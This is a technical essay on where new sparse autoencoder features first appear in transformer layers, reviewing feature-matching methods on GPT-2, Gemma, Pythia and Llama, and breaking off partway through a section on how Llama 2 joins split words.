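# Where New Sparse Autoencoder Features First Appear in a Transformer's Forward Pass

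## What it means for a feature to be new at a layer

A transformer language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which adds to a set of internal vectors. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those vectors represent, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide network that reconstructs the vectors from a few active units out of many. A feature is one unit of a trained SAE, together with the direction it detects and the direction it writes. Many features are easy to interpret. For example, one fires on the word "panic" and another on apostrophes.

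Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, and many of the features at one layer have no match one layer earlier. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, counted these features in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They recorded feature activations over 10 million tokens and said that a feature "appears" at a layer if no feature in the previous layer correlates with it at 0.95 or more. More than half of the features at each layer appeared there, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. The cut-off is strict, so some of these are probably old features in slightly altered form. Many others remain, and the model's attention sublayer, its MLP sublayer, or the two together may have produced them. It is also possible that the model produced nothing new and the second SAE decomposed the same vectors differently.

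### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each, called the token's embedding. From then on it keeps one vector per token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all sublayers so far. Information that a sublayer adds therefore stays in the stream unless a later sublayer adds its negative, and the paper reports hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this.

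Each layer has two sublayers. Attention moves information between positions. The MLP works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. In most models attention goes first. If x is the residual stream at the layer's input,

y = x + attention(x)

z = y + MLP(y)

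and z is the layer's output. The MLP thus works on what attention has just written. Some models differ here. Pythia, a family of research models from EleutherAI, runs the two sublayers in parallel, z = x + attention(x) + MLP(x), so a Pythia MLP cannot respond to what attention fetched until the next layer. Models also rescale the stream before each sublayer reads it. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their algebra, because apart from a varying scale factor it folds into the neighbouring weights.

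### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes the vector x from one place in the model and computes

c = ReLU(Ex + p)

x̂ = Dc + q

where c lists how strongly each unit fires and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each row of the matrix E is one unit's encoder direction, which decides how strongly the unit fires, and each column of D is its decoder direction, the vector the unit adds when it does. The vectors p and q are learned offsets. There are more units than x has entries, so without some further constraint the solution would be far from unique. Training supplies the constraint by minimising

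‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … )

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises any activation, which pushes most units to zero on any given token.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) used this loss on the residual streams of small Pythia models, with D fixed as the transpose of E. Later SAEs mostly let the two matrices differ, and many control sparsity differently. TopK keeps only the k largest activations, and JumpReLU sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero. Researchers typically train SAEs on a layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) uses SAEs from all three places to sort features into four groups by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.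 One group contains the "newborn" features, which are features at the layer's output that match a feature in the attention or MLP output but none in the layer's input.

### Three senses of "new"

Suppose a model reads "Michael Jordan" and, for simplicity, that each name is one token. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a blog post on what linear probes can extract from language models, uses this name as an example of two simple facts that would be useful for a model to combine.

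At first, the vector at the "Jordan" position holds only the surname. If an attention head then copies over the fact that the previous token was "Michael", that fact is new at this position, though it was already present one position to the left. Because an SAE uses the same features at every position, the SAEs at the layers before and after the copying could both have a feature for "the first name is Michael". Comparing their decoder directions would then show nothing new. Detecting the change requires comparing activations on the "Jordan" token.

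A feature can also be new as a direction in the residual stream, when a sublayer writes along a direction where the stream previously held nothing. The information may still be old, as when a head copies a fact from one direction to another at the same position.

The most demanding sense of "new" is that something has become linearly readable, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations now recovers it and none did before. This matters because every sublayer begins by taking weighted sums of the stream. In Shannon's information theory, no layer can create information, since processing a signal never increases what it carries about anything else. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead fixes a set of allowed predictors and measures how much the signal improves the best prediction they can make. If every predictor is allowed,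 the result is Shannon's mutual information. If only linear predictors are allowed, it is the amount of variance that a linear regression explains, or R² times the total variance. Computation can increase this usable information. For example, decrypting a message adds no information in Shannon's sense, but a reader with limited computing power can do much more with the plain text.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two standards for recovering a feature that takes the values 0 and 1. Under the weaker standard, some weighted sum is always higher when the feature is present than when it is absent, so a threshold can tell the cases apart. Under the stronger standard, some weighted sum is within a small error ε of the feature's actual value on every input. The paper uses the stronger standard because the gap between present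 and absent can be arbitrarily small under the weaker one. If two features meet only the weaker standard, there may be no single MLP layer that can make their AND separable even by a threshold.

### Attention with a fixed pattern

For each position an attention head computes a pattern, a list of weights saying how much to draw from each position. Write A(i, j) for the weight that position i gives to position j, and M for the product of the head's value and output matrices. Following Elhage and colleagues, the head's output at position i is

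h(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) M x(j)

With the attention pattern held fixed, an attention head's output is a linear function of the residual stream. If "Jordan" puts all its attention weight on "Michael", the head adds the vector M x(Michael) at the "Jordan" position, where M is the head's linear map and x(Michael) is the residual stream at "Michael". This content is new at that position. If M also changes the vector's direction, the resulting direction may be new to the stream as well.

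The feature is not newly readable in the head's output, because any weighted sum that reads it there could have been computed from the head's input. If the weights r read the output Mx, then r · Mx = (Mᵀr) · x, so the weights Mᵀr give the same reading from x. When the head draws on several positions, the equivalent reading is a weighted sum over all their old vectors, and adding more linear maps doesn't change this. A probe confined to the "Jordan" position does gain from the copying, because it could not read the other positions' vectors before.

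A real transformer computes its attention patterns from the same residual stream through a softmax, so attention has a nonlinearity of its own, which matters most for induction features. Once the pattern is given, though, anything newly readable has to come from the MLP.

### A toy MLP that computes something

Let a and b be two features, each equal to 0 or 1, say "first name Michael" and "last name Jordan". Attention has already brought both to one position, where they lie along orthogonal unit vectors u and v, so the residual stream is au + bv. An MLP neuron then computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which Hänni and colleagues use as the simplest way for a neuron to compute AND. The neuron writes its result along a third direction w, orthogonal to u and v.

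| a | b | a + b − 1 | Output of the unit | Stream after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | u |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | v |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | u + v + w |

The direction w is new, but whether "a and b" is newly readable depends on the standard. Before the MLP runs, the rule "a + b is greater than 1.5" already picks out the last row, so "a and b" was already readable by the weaker standard. The post on XORs makes the same point about AND and OR in general.

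Before the MLP, no weighted sum of a and b can equal their AND, even with a constant added. Any function of the form f = αa + βb + γ satisfies f(1,1) + f(0,0) = f(1,0) + f(0,1), but for AND the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. The absolute errors over the four cases therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. The best choice, a/2 + b/2 − 1/4, is off by exactly 1/4 in every case. After the MLP, reading along w gives the AND exactly.

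The gain in R² depends on how rare the features are. If a and b each hold on half of all tokens, independently, the best weighted sum explains two thirds of the variance of a AND b before the MLP runs. If each holds on one token in a hundred, it explains about 2%. After the MLP runs, the best weighted sum explains 100% in both cases. SAE features are mostly rare, so the second case is more realistic, and in that case nearly all the variance a linear reader can explain comes from the MLP.

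XOR, which holds when exactly one of a and b holds, is new by either standard. The same identity shows that no threshold on a weighted sum of a and b can pick it out. Once w is in the stream, however, a + b minus twice the reading along w gives XOR exactly, even though no unit was built to compute it. Because of such side effects, we should be careful about inferring that a feature has a purpose from the fact that it can be read. The post's author trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B for combinations with no obvious use, such as whether exactly one of "the statement begins with Alice's name" and "the statement is a negation" holds, and got perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. After shuffling the model's weights as a test, the author concluded that chance alone did not explain the result. A commenter who tried something similar on another model reached only 75%, which is about what OR alone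 would give. There is also theoretical support for chance as an explanation, since Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough MLP with random weights already represents the AND of every pair of its inputs to within a small error, provided few inputs are active at once.

They also show that a real MLP doesn't need a separate neuron for each AND. Each neuron can detect whether at least two features in a random subset are active, and averaging over the neurons whose subsets contain both a and b gives the AND of a and b. So a feature can be new at an MLP's output even if no single neuron computes it.

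### The look-alike

Suppose neither sublayer writes anything to the stream, so it is still au + bv after the layer. The SAE for the earlier layer has one unit for u and one for v. The SAE for the later layer, trained separately, has a third unit with decoder direction (u + v)/√2.

Under the loss above this is a bargain. When a and b are both present, separate units must each fire at 1, for a total activation of 2. The pair unit does the same job alone at √2, or about 1.41, with the same perfect reconstruction. The encoder can implement this without trouble:

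- pair unit: √2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)
- unit for u: ReLU(a − b)
- unit for v: ReLU(b − a)

Whenever anything is present, exactly one unit fires. The AND formula appears again, but here it is in the SAE, and the language model computed nothing. The pair unit fires on exactly the same tokens as a unit for w would, so neither a list of its strongest examples nor any correlation based on activations can distinguish the two.

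The pair unit's direction has cosine 1/√2, or about 0.71, with both u and v, while the truly new direction w has cosine 0 with both. The pair unit therefore counts as new if a match requires a cosine of 0.75, but not if 0.7 is enough. A unit that merges three features equally has cosine 0.58 with each, so it looks new at either cut-off. A cosine of 0.71 can also occur when a sublayer has written something to the stream. If a head copies a onto a fresh direction t, the stream then carries a(u + t), and a unit for u + t has cosine 0.71 with the old u, even though nothing has become newly readable.

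The tendency of SAEs to merge features into one unit is well documented. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example that sparsity favours a "red triangle" unit over separate "red" and "triangle" units when the two often occur together. The paper also describes how a punctuation unit can split into separate units for commas, periods and question marks. If this happens only in the later SAE, those units could also look new. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. An SAE's loss doesn't measure what later layers do with the vector. Even if a model handles colour and shape separately, sparsity will therefore favour "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle" in an SAE with four units, because each input then activates one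 unit instead of two.

Correlation between the features causes this. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), an SAE with four units recovered four orthogonal features perfectly when they fired independently. When one feature fired only in the presence of another, the two corresponding units no longer matched the true features. An earlier toy experiment, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy*, is weaker evidence. Its SAEs nearly always learned pairs instead of the four intended features, but in the first dataset those features always occurred in pairs of equal strength. A commenter pointed out that this made the pairs the natural directions of the data, and the author agreed. When three quarters of the examples contained a single feature, the SAEs found the true features more often, though still not reliably. The look-alike is therefore an error only if a and b sometimes occur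 apart.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer the best account of when merging should stop. They call merged directions "molecules" and attribute them to an SAE having too few units. A very small vocabulary might include a word for "tree by a sidewalk", but a larger one does better with "tree" and "sidewalk", which also cover trees that stand alone. In a 2,048-unit SAE, they found a unit for the prefix "ab" whose direction was roughly 0.85 parts "ab" and 0.36 parts the more general "a". They predict that such mixtures break up as the SAE grows, provided its sparsity is set sensibly. About 70% of the directions in their 4,096-unit SAEs had a match in every larger one up to 131,072 units, at a cosine of 0.7, which is encouraging for large SAEs. But the experiments compared SAEs of different sizes on text-embedding models, so they do not show how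 many look-alikes turn up between adjacent layers of a language model.

Balcells and colleagues describe a layer-2 feature in GPT-2 small for mentions of Estonia that fires almost only when two layer-1 features do, one for the Baltic region and one for place names with a focus on Estonia. The MLP may be computing an AND of the two and writing the result in a new direction, or the SAE may have learned a single feature for a frequent pair. Switching off one of the layer-1 features would not distinguish these explanations, because the layer-2 feature would stop firing in either case. Running the layer-2 SAE on layer-1 activations would be more informative, since a feature for the pair would already fire there and a feature for a new direction would not. Examining each sublayer's output directly would also help.

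## Tracing feature origins in Gemma 2 2B

Laptev and colleagues examined sublayer outputs in this way for Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer open model from Google. For each feature at a layer's output, they looked for the most similar feature in the layer's input, its attention output and its MLP output. The search uses only the SAEs' decoder directions, so it needs no text and can cover every feature in the model. They then ran text through the model to test whether the matches were meaningful. A close match in the MLP output is decent evidence that the MLP wrote the feature, but a missing match is much weaker evidence that it didn't. The method provides little evidence about attention's role.

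### The matching rule

Take a feature at the layer's output with decoder direction f. Let P be one of the three other places, and let d₁, d₂, … be the decoder directions of the SAE there, all of length 1. The score for P is the highest cosine similarity between f and any of them:

s(P) = maxₖ f · dₖ

This gives three scores: s(R) for the layer's input, s(A) for the attention output and s(M) for the MLP output. Laptev and colleagues interpret them as follows.

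| s(R) | s(M) and s(A) | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| high | both low | translated: the feature existed in the input and the stream carried it over |
| high | at least one high | processed: a sublayer probably modified an existing feature |
| low | at least one high | newborn: a sublayer may have created the feature |
| low | both low | unexplained |

The boundary between a high and a low cosine differs from layer to layer. There is always a best match for f, even if it is a poor one. As a rough guide, if f and 16,384 other directions were all random in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, the best cosine would be about 0.08.

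One of the paper's own examples shows how much depends on the boundary. A feature at the output of layer 7 fires on technical terms for particle physics measurements. Its best match in the MLP output has a cosine of 0.82. Its best match in the layer's input, a feature for dark matter experiments, has a cosine of 0.30. By the table this looks like a newborn feature, but Laptev and colleagues class it as processed, because they think the MLP added a new shade of meaning to physics content that was already there. If 0.30 counts as high, not many features will qualify as newborn. The example also shows that a high cosine doesn't guarantee the same meaning, since the automatic label of the MLP feature is about datasets and classification in statistics and machine learning. (Such labels are often wrong, so the two features may be closer than they sound.)

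*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for every layer and sublayer of the model, and Laptev and colleagues used the ones with about 16,000 features. The attention SAEs in that release don't fit the method because they decompose the attention heads' outputs before the model multiplies them by its output matrix and normalises the result, so their directions have 2,048 entries instead of 2,304. Laptev and colleagues therefore followed the same recipe to train their own SAEs on what attention adds to the stream. They could instead have multiplied the published directions by the output matrix and the normalisation's fixed weights, since the rest of the normalisation only changes the scale.

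### Checking the matches on text

Two features can have similar decoder directions without firing on the same tokens. To test for this, Laptev and colleagues drew 250 samples from each of four datasets (web pages, short synthetic stories, mathematical texts and Python code) and picked five random tokens per sample, for a total of 5,000. For every feature active at a layer's output on one of these tokens, they recorded which of its three best matches also fired. If only the MLP match fired, the feature went into a group called "From MLP". If the matches in the MLP output and in the layer's input both fired, it went into "From RES & MLP", where RES stands for the residual stream. There are seven such combinations, plus an eighth group, "From nowhere", for cases where none of the three fired. The sorting sets no minimum cosine similarity, so a feature can be placed in "From MLP" even if its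 MLP match is poor.

The groups still differ in their cosines. Features in "From MLP" tend to have a high s(M) and a low s(R), which is the newborn pattern. The paper compares every pair of groups with a rank test at p < 0.001, separately for each layer and dataset. "From MLP" and "From MLP & ATT" differ only in whether the attention match fires, and their s(A) scores differed in 100% of the tests, compared with 67% for s(R) and 72% for s(M). So the cosines, which are computed from the weights alone, carry information about which features fire together.

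The largest group, however, was "From nowhere", the features for which the method found no origin. Laptev and colleagues suggest that some features fire sporadically or that the matching went wrong.

A feature's group can also change from token to token. A feature that falls into "From ATT" on one token has a 45% chance of also appearing in "From RES & ATT". Some of this switching may be real, because a fact can reach one position through this layer's attention and another through an earlier layer's. The same feature could then be new at the first position and already present at the second.

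Laptev and colleagues see three stretches of layers in the model. The shares of the groups are unsettled in layers 0 to 5, which they read as a noisy early stage of processing, and fairly steady in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16 on, "From RES" grows, while "From MLP" rises briefly around layer 18 and then shrinks. They conclude that the later layers form fewer new features and mostly pass on old ones.

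### Removing the matched feature

Features can fire together without one causing the other, so Laptev and colleagues also ran interventions. They sampled 13,106 active features from 35 web texts at layers 6, 12 and 18, and excluded "From nowhere" features from the interventions. To remove a matched feature that fires with strength a and has decoder direction v, they subtracted a · v from the vector at that point in the model and recomputed everything after it. They counted the intervention as a success if the feature at the layer's output then stopped firing.

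Removing the best match worked much better than removing a random one of the top five, so ranking by cosine similarity picks out something causal. For matches in the MLP and attention outputs, removing all five worked about as well as removing only the best. When a feature had several active matches, all of them usually had to be removed to silence it. Even then, in many cases the feature was as likely to keep firing with no identifiable origin as to switch off. Laptev and colleagues take this as a sign that the method misses some causes, and they seem right.

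For matches in the MLP output, part of the success follows from arithmetic. If e is the target feature's encoder direction, subtracting a · v from the MLP output lowers the target's pre-activation by a(e · v). The method chose v because it resembles the target's decoder direction, and an SAE feature's encoder and decoder directions are usually similar. We should therefore expect a large drop whenever the match is close and fires strongly. The experiment confirms that the MLP's contribution along v helps keep the target active, but it can't show what the MLP computed that contribution from.

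Removing a feature at the layer's input is more informative, because the effects also pass through attention and the MLP. In the groups with a match in both the input and a sublayer, removing the input match switched off the sublayer match about as often as it switched off the target entirely. This is good evidence that some sublayer features depend on the input feature they resemble, as they must if the "processed" reading is correct.

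The results also contained some noise, as removing an MLP feature sometimes gave the target a new match in the attention output. In Gemma 2 the MLP runs after attention, so its output can't affect attention in the same layer. Laptev and colleagues note that this is unexpected and treat it as sporadic.

### When the earlier SAE has no match

A low s(R) means that no feature of the earlier SAE points along f. The stream may still have carried information along f that the SAE failed to learn. How often this happens matters because both "newborn" and "unexplained" depend on a low s(R).

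Many false alarms are likely, for several reasons. Two SAEs trained on identical activations can learn very different features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that only 4.81% of the features in one very wide SAE for Gemma 3 4B recurred in another that differed only in its random seed. Badly set sparsity can also cause false alarms. In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), allowing too many or too few active units turned the decoder directions into mixtures of several true features. A mixture in either layer's SAE lowers the cosine between features that should match. The cosine also falls when a later unit merges two old features, as the unit for u + v does.

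The activation test can also fail because a matched unit may point in the right direction but not fire when its feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied this in a toy model that squeezes 32 known features into 8 dimensions. The model represented 22 of them, and Bal counted an SAE unit as a match if its cosine with the true feature was at least 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched units never fired when their feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a degraded SAE. A small check on GPT-2 small found 1 such unit among 7, which is too few to estimate a rate. If the SAE for a layer's input contains such units, old features will end up in "From MLP" or "From nowhere".

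The most relevant test on a real model is more reassuring, though it examined disappearing features rather than new ones. Balcells and colleagues took features of GPT-2 small that had no counterpart one layer later and checked whether they survived in the next layer's SAE error, the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct. They found no sign of the features there, and suggest that the features had split or merged. For newborn features, we'd want to check whether the new direction is already present in the error of the earlier layer's SAE. If it is, the feature existed before the layer where an SAE first finds it.

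### Causal relations that cosine similarity misses

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing features in pairs is the wrong approach, because a feature in the layer's input and a feature in the MLP output may jointly activate a feature at the layer's output that resembles neither. They therefore look for triples s + u → t, where s is the input feature, u the MLP feature and t the target. They call the resulting catalogue a transition atlas.

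The main experiment uses layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with SAEs trained on the layer's input, MLP output and final output. Droste and colleagues ran 20 million tokens through the model and kept the 64 strongest features per token. To estimate the MLP's effect on a target, they encoded the layer's output twice with the same SAE, once as it was and once after subtracting the MLP's output m:

Δt = t(z) − t(z − m)

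Here z is the layer's output and t(z) is how strongly the target fires on it. They used this quantity to select candidate triples and then scored each one by

[E(t | s, u) − E(t | s) − E(t | u) + E(t)] / std(t)

where E(t | s, u) is the target's average activation when s and u both fire. The score is zero if s and u fire independently and their effects on t simply add up. It resembles the identity that rules out AND as a weighted sum, and a high score means that the target responds to the pair more than to its members separately.

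Finally, they tested the triples causally by removing u's contribution from the MLP output on tokens where s and u both fire, then re-encoding the result. They called the effect strong if the target's average activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations in either direction. The table compares the strong triples with the cosine scores and includes a smaller run on Gemma 3 4B with pretrained SAEs.

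| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma 3 4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested by removal | 262,735 | top-ranked 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong, but both cosines with t below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong, but both cosines with t below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

On Pythia, a cosine threshold of 0.7 misses most of the strong triples. The problem is much milder on Gemma, where Droste and colleagues found 68.2% of the strong triples among the 30,000 with the highest cosine between u and t. The cosine between s and t recovered only 13.8%.

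I think these numbers show that decoder cosine misses many causal relations, but not how often it gets a feature's origin wrong. The percentages count triples, and the same u and t can appear in many triples with different input features, so a few pairs could account for a large part of the 88%. Laptev and colleagues look for a single best match per place, so their method could never recover most of a list like this. They also used looser thresholds, keeping MLP matches with cosines as low as 0.15 or 0.25 when they traced features through the model for their steering experiments.

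The threshold for a strong effect is also lower than it sounds. Suppose a feature fires on one token in a thousand, always with the same strength. If the standard deviation is computed over all tokens, as the formula suggests, it is about 3% of that strength, and a change of 6% counts as strong. Laptev and colleagues, by contrast, required the feature to stop firing. The test also ignores the direction of the change, so the strong triples may include cases that are not births because the MLP feature suppresses the target.

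Removing u tests only whether u affects t, since the input feature s is used only to select the tokens. To test the role of s, Droste and colleagues separately removed s and measured u. Among the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 91.9% showed a strong effect, with a median of 40.6 standard deviations. MLP features can therefore depend heavily on particular input features, although we can't judge from top-ranked pairs how common this is. Some targets could also still be look-alikes that merge s and u.

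On Gemma, the choice of triples may have put cosine at a disadvantage. If the MLP writes a feature directly, the target fires whenever u does, whether or not s does. The score for such a triple is about zero when s and u are independent, so it would rank low and might fall outside the top 30,000. Cosine still recovered two thirds of the strong triples, which is fairly encouraging for the 2025 method, especially since Gemma 3 is much closer to Gemma 2 than Pythia is.

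Δt may be the most useful part of the alternative. It applies one SAE to both vectors, so it doesn't depend on an earlier SAE having learned the feature. If the target feature already fires before the MLP's output is added to the residual stream, the MLP didn't create it, and no matching is needed. However, the subtraction produces vectors unlike those the SAE was trained on, so some readings will be inaccurate. The atlas also takes far more compute than comparing weights, and it covers only MLPs, at one pair of layers in each model.

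*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) offers a different replacement. It represents each feature by the activation vectors on the tokens where the feature fires most strongly. The distance between two features is how far one set of vectors must move to match the other. To compare methods, Cao, Do and Thai had a language model caption 100 pairs of matched features and judge whether the captions were similar. On residual stream SAEs for neighbouring layers of GPT-2, the judge accepted 66.2% of the matches made by decoder cosine and 68.2% of theirs, which is no real difference. On MLP-output SAEs for layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 20.4% and 58.6%.

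The gap on Gemma is large, but it comes from comparing two successive MLPs, and there is no particular reason to expect them to write the same features in the same directions. Laptev and colleagues instead compare an MLP's output with the residual stream it writes to. The judge also worked from captions of the tokens on which features fire, which favours a method based on those tokens. Like any comparison based on activations, the method can't distinguish a new direction from a merged unit.

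Cao and colleagues' results cast more doubt on long chains of matches. Laptev and colleagues link their layer-by-layer matches into "flow graphs" that trace a feature through the whole model. One graph starts from a layer-12 feature for London. Other researchers had found that strongly amplifying this feature made the model produce text about fashion. The chain leads back to fashion-related features in earlier layers, which would explain the behaviour. But when Cao and colleagues matched layer 5 of GPT-2 to layer 11, the judge accepted only 7.8% of the matches made through a chain, against 20.0% of direct matches. Some of the rejected chains may be correct, since a feature can change its meaning over six layers. Still, a chain that leads to interesting features is weak evidence by itself.

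### Which of the 2025 conclusions hold up

The best-supported conclusion is that a close match in the MLP output identifies a feature the MLP writes. In the Pythia run by Droste and colleagues, 70.2% of the triples with a cosine of at least 0.7 between u and t had a strong effect, compared with about 14% of all other triples. Droste and colleagues say this confirms the earlier finding. It is less certain that such a feature is also new, because that depends on the low s(R).

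Results from a second model give some support to the three-part profile over depth. Laptev and colleagues repeated the activation test on Llama 3.1 8B, using the SAEs from *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which were trained on the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of all 32 layers. They again saw three stretches, at layers 0 to 8, 9 to 16 and 17 to 31, with "From RES" growing in the last. A different team trained these SAEs by a different method, so the pattern is probably not a quirk of the Gemma SAEs.

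The finding of fewer new features in later layers is harder to reconcile with the rising share of new features that Balcells and colleagues found in the later layers of GPT-2 small. Laptev and colleagues count a feature every time it fires, so common features dominate, whereas Balcells and colleagues count each feature once. Late layers could therefore contain many rare new features while most of the activity on any given token comes from old ones. Nobody has checked this on a single model, so for now "fewer new features in later layers" should be read as a claim about feature activity.

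The Gemma results are not good evidence that features rarely originate in attention. The groups involving attention were small, but Laptev and colleagues warned that their own attention SAEs might be the reason. The paper's main text cites the Llama results as a sign that attention features are rare in both models. I'd go with the appendix, which reports nearly the opposite. It says that the groups are much more even in Llama and that attention features are clearly prevalent. Laptev and colleagues conclude there that their Gemma SAEs were perhaps not trained well enough, and they expect the Llama proportions to be closer to the truth.

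Better attention SAEs would still not show what each sublayer contributes to a new feature. In Gemma 2, the MLP runs after attention and its input includes attention's output, although the paper describes both as reading the layer's input. Suppose attention copies "Michael" to the "Jordan" position and the MLP then writes a new direction for the full name. The new feature will match something in the MLP output and nothing in the attention output, so it will be classified as "From MLP", even though the MLP could not have computed it without attention. The Gemma 3 triples have the same limitation because they contain no attention feature. Testing whether attention was necessary would require removing its output at that position, rerunning the MLP and checking whether the feature still fires.

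## Joining the pieces of a split word in Llama 2 7B

Researchers have run experiments of this kind on a simpler case, single words that the tokenizer splits into pieces. The pieces often mean nothing on their own. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer open model from Meta, splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Detokenization is the process by which a model turns such pieces into a representation of the word. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so this representation usually forms at the word's last piece.

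In Llama 2 7B, attention carries information about a split word's earlier pieces to its last piece, and the MLP appears to combine it with information about the last piece. The evidence is stronger for attention's role than for the MLP's. Researchers disagree about whether the MLP retrieves a stored word or composes one from its pieces.

### Earlier evidence that models form whole words

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "detokenization" to Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 described early-layer neurons that respond to multi-token words, such as "Libertarian", which their tokenizer split into "Libert" and "arian". *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) later proposed that all language models process text in four stages, starting with detokenization, though it noted that the stages overlap.

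Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched Pythia models for neurons that each detect one of 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". A neuron had to fire on the pair, but not when either word was paired with a different word. Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also fired on many unrelated phrases. One that responded to "prime factors" fired most strongly on German words beginning with "Schönhe". The neurons were much more informative together. The sum of three neurons' activations separated "social security" almost completely from every other combination of tokens in the data. This fits the proof by Hänni and colleagues that an MLP can compute an AND without dedicating a neuron to it.

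Feucht and colleagues found a different sign of detokenization. They trained linear probes to predict the current token, or a nearby one, from the residual stream at a single position. The probes' accuracy fell sharply within the first few layers at the last token of a multi-token word or a name, but not at other tokens. Early layers may be removing information about the pieces as they form the word, or large additions to the residual stream could be obscuring it. They then used this "erasure" to search 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences that the model treats as units. For Llama 2 7B, they recovered about 1,800 sequences, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities. The search missed the great majority of the multi-token words in the articles, so erasure is a poor way to detect them, even if the effect is real on average.

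The most direct evidence for whole-word representations comes from *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took the residual stream vector at the last token of a multi-token word and inserted it, in place of a word's embedding, into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B produced the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such vectors as input. A single vector must have contained enough information to identify the whole word. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that models have an "inner lexicon" that is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary but doesn't include every word.

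Kamoda and colleagues studied the attention side using only the weights of GPT-2 small. This model adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so the score that decides how much position i attends to position j in the first layer splits into six terms. One of them compares the two tokens and ignores their positions:

e(i) W e(j)ᵀ / (σ(i) σ(j))

Here e(i) and e(j) are the token embeddings, W is the head's combined query and key matrix, and the σ's rescale the input. For the token "iens", they computed this term against all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7 the highest score went to "sap", which makes "sapiens", and the second highest to "Al", which makes "Aliens". They then checked how well each head's scores rank real two-token sequences by their frequency in web text. Head 7 did best, with an average AUROC of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The terms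 that depend only on position also give nearby tokens higher scores. So the first attention layer of GPT-2 small is set up to attend to nearby tokens that often form a word with the current one. This doesn't show how the model uses the information afterwards.

### Measuring whether a split word comes together

Kaplan and colleagues had proposed a two-stage account, in which attention gathers the pieces and the MLP then produces the word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) tested the two stages separately. They took words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and split them artificially, for example feeding "poor" to the model as po|or. The vector that the model produces for the unsplit word then serves as a reference for the split one.

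They call their measure canonicity:

canonicity = cos(z₃₀(split word, last piece), z₃₀(whole word))

where z₃₀ is the residual stream at the output of layer 30. Layers count from zero, so this is the second to last of the 32. Busigin and Pinter avoided the final layer because it reshapes the stream to predict the next token.

Canonicity predicts the model's behaviour fairly well. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. For example, after ad|vanced, the model continues with words like "technology", much as it does after the normal token for "advanced". After advance|d, it predicts "raft" or "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

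A low score does not always mean that the model has lost the word. Busigin and Pinter point out that a split word could lead to a different vector that serves later layers just as well. The 24% agreement in the lowest fifth might include some cases like this.

### Separating attention from the MLP

Busigin and Pinter paired splits that share one piece and differ in the other. In each pair, one split has high canonicity and the other has low.

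- First piece differs: po|or gives "poor" successfully (0.91), while err|or fails to give "error" (0.48).
- Second piece differs: fo|lder gives "folder" successfully (0.94), while fo|od fails to give "food" (0.51).

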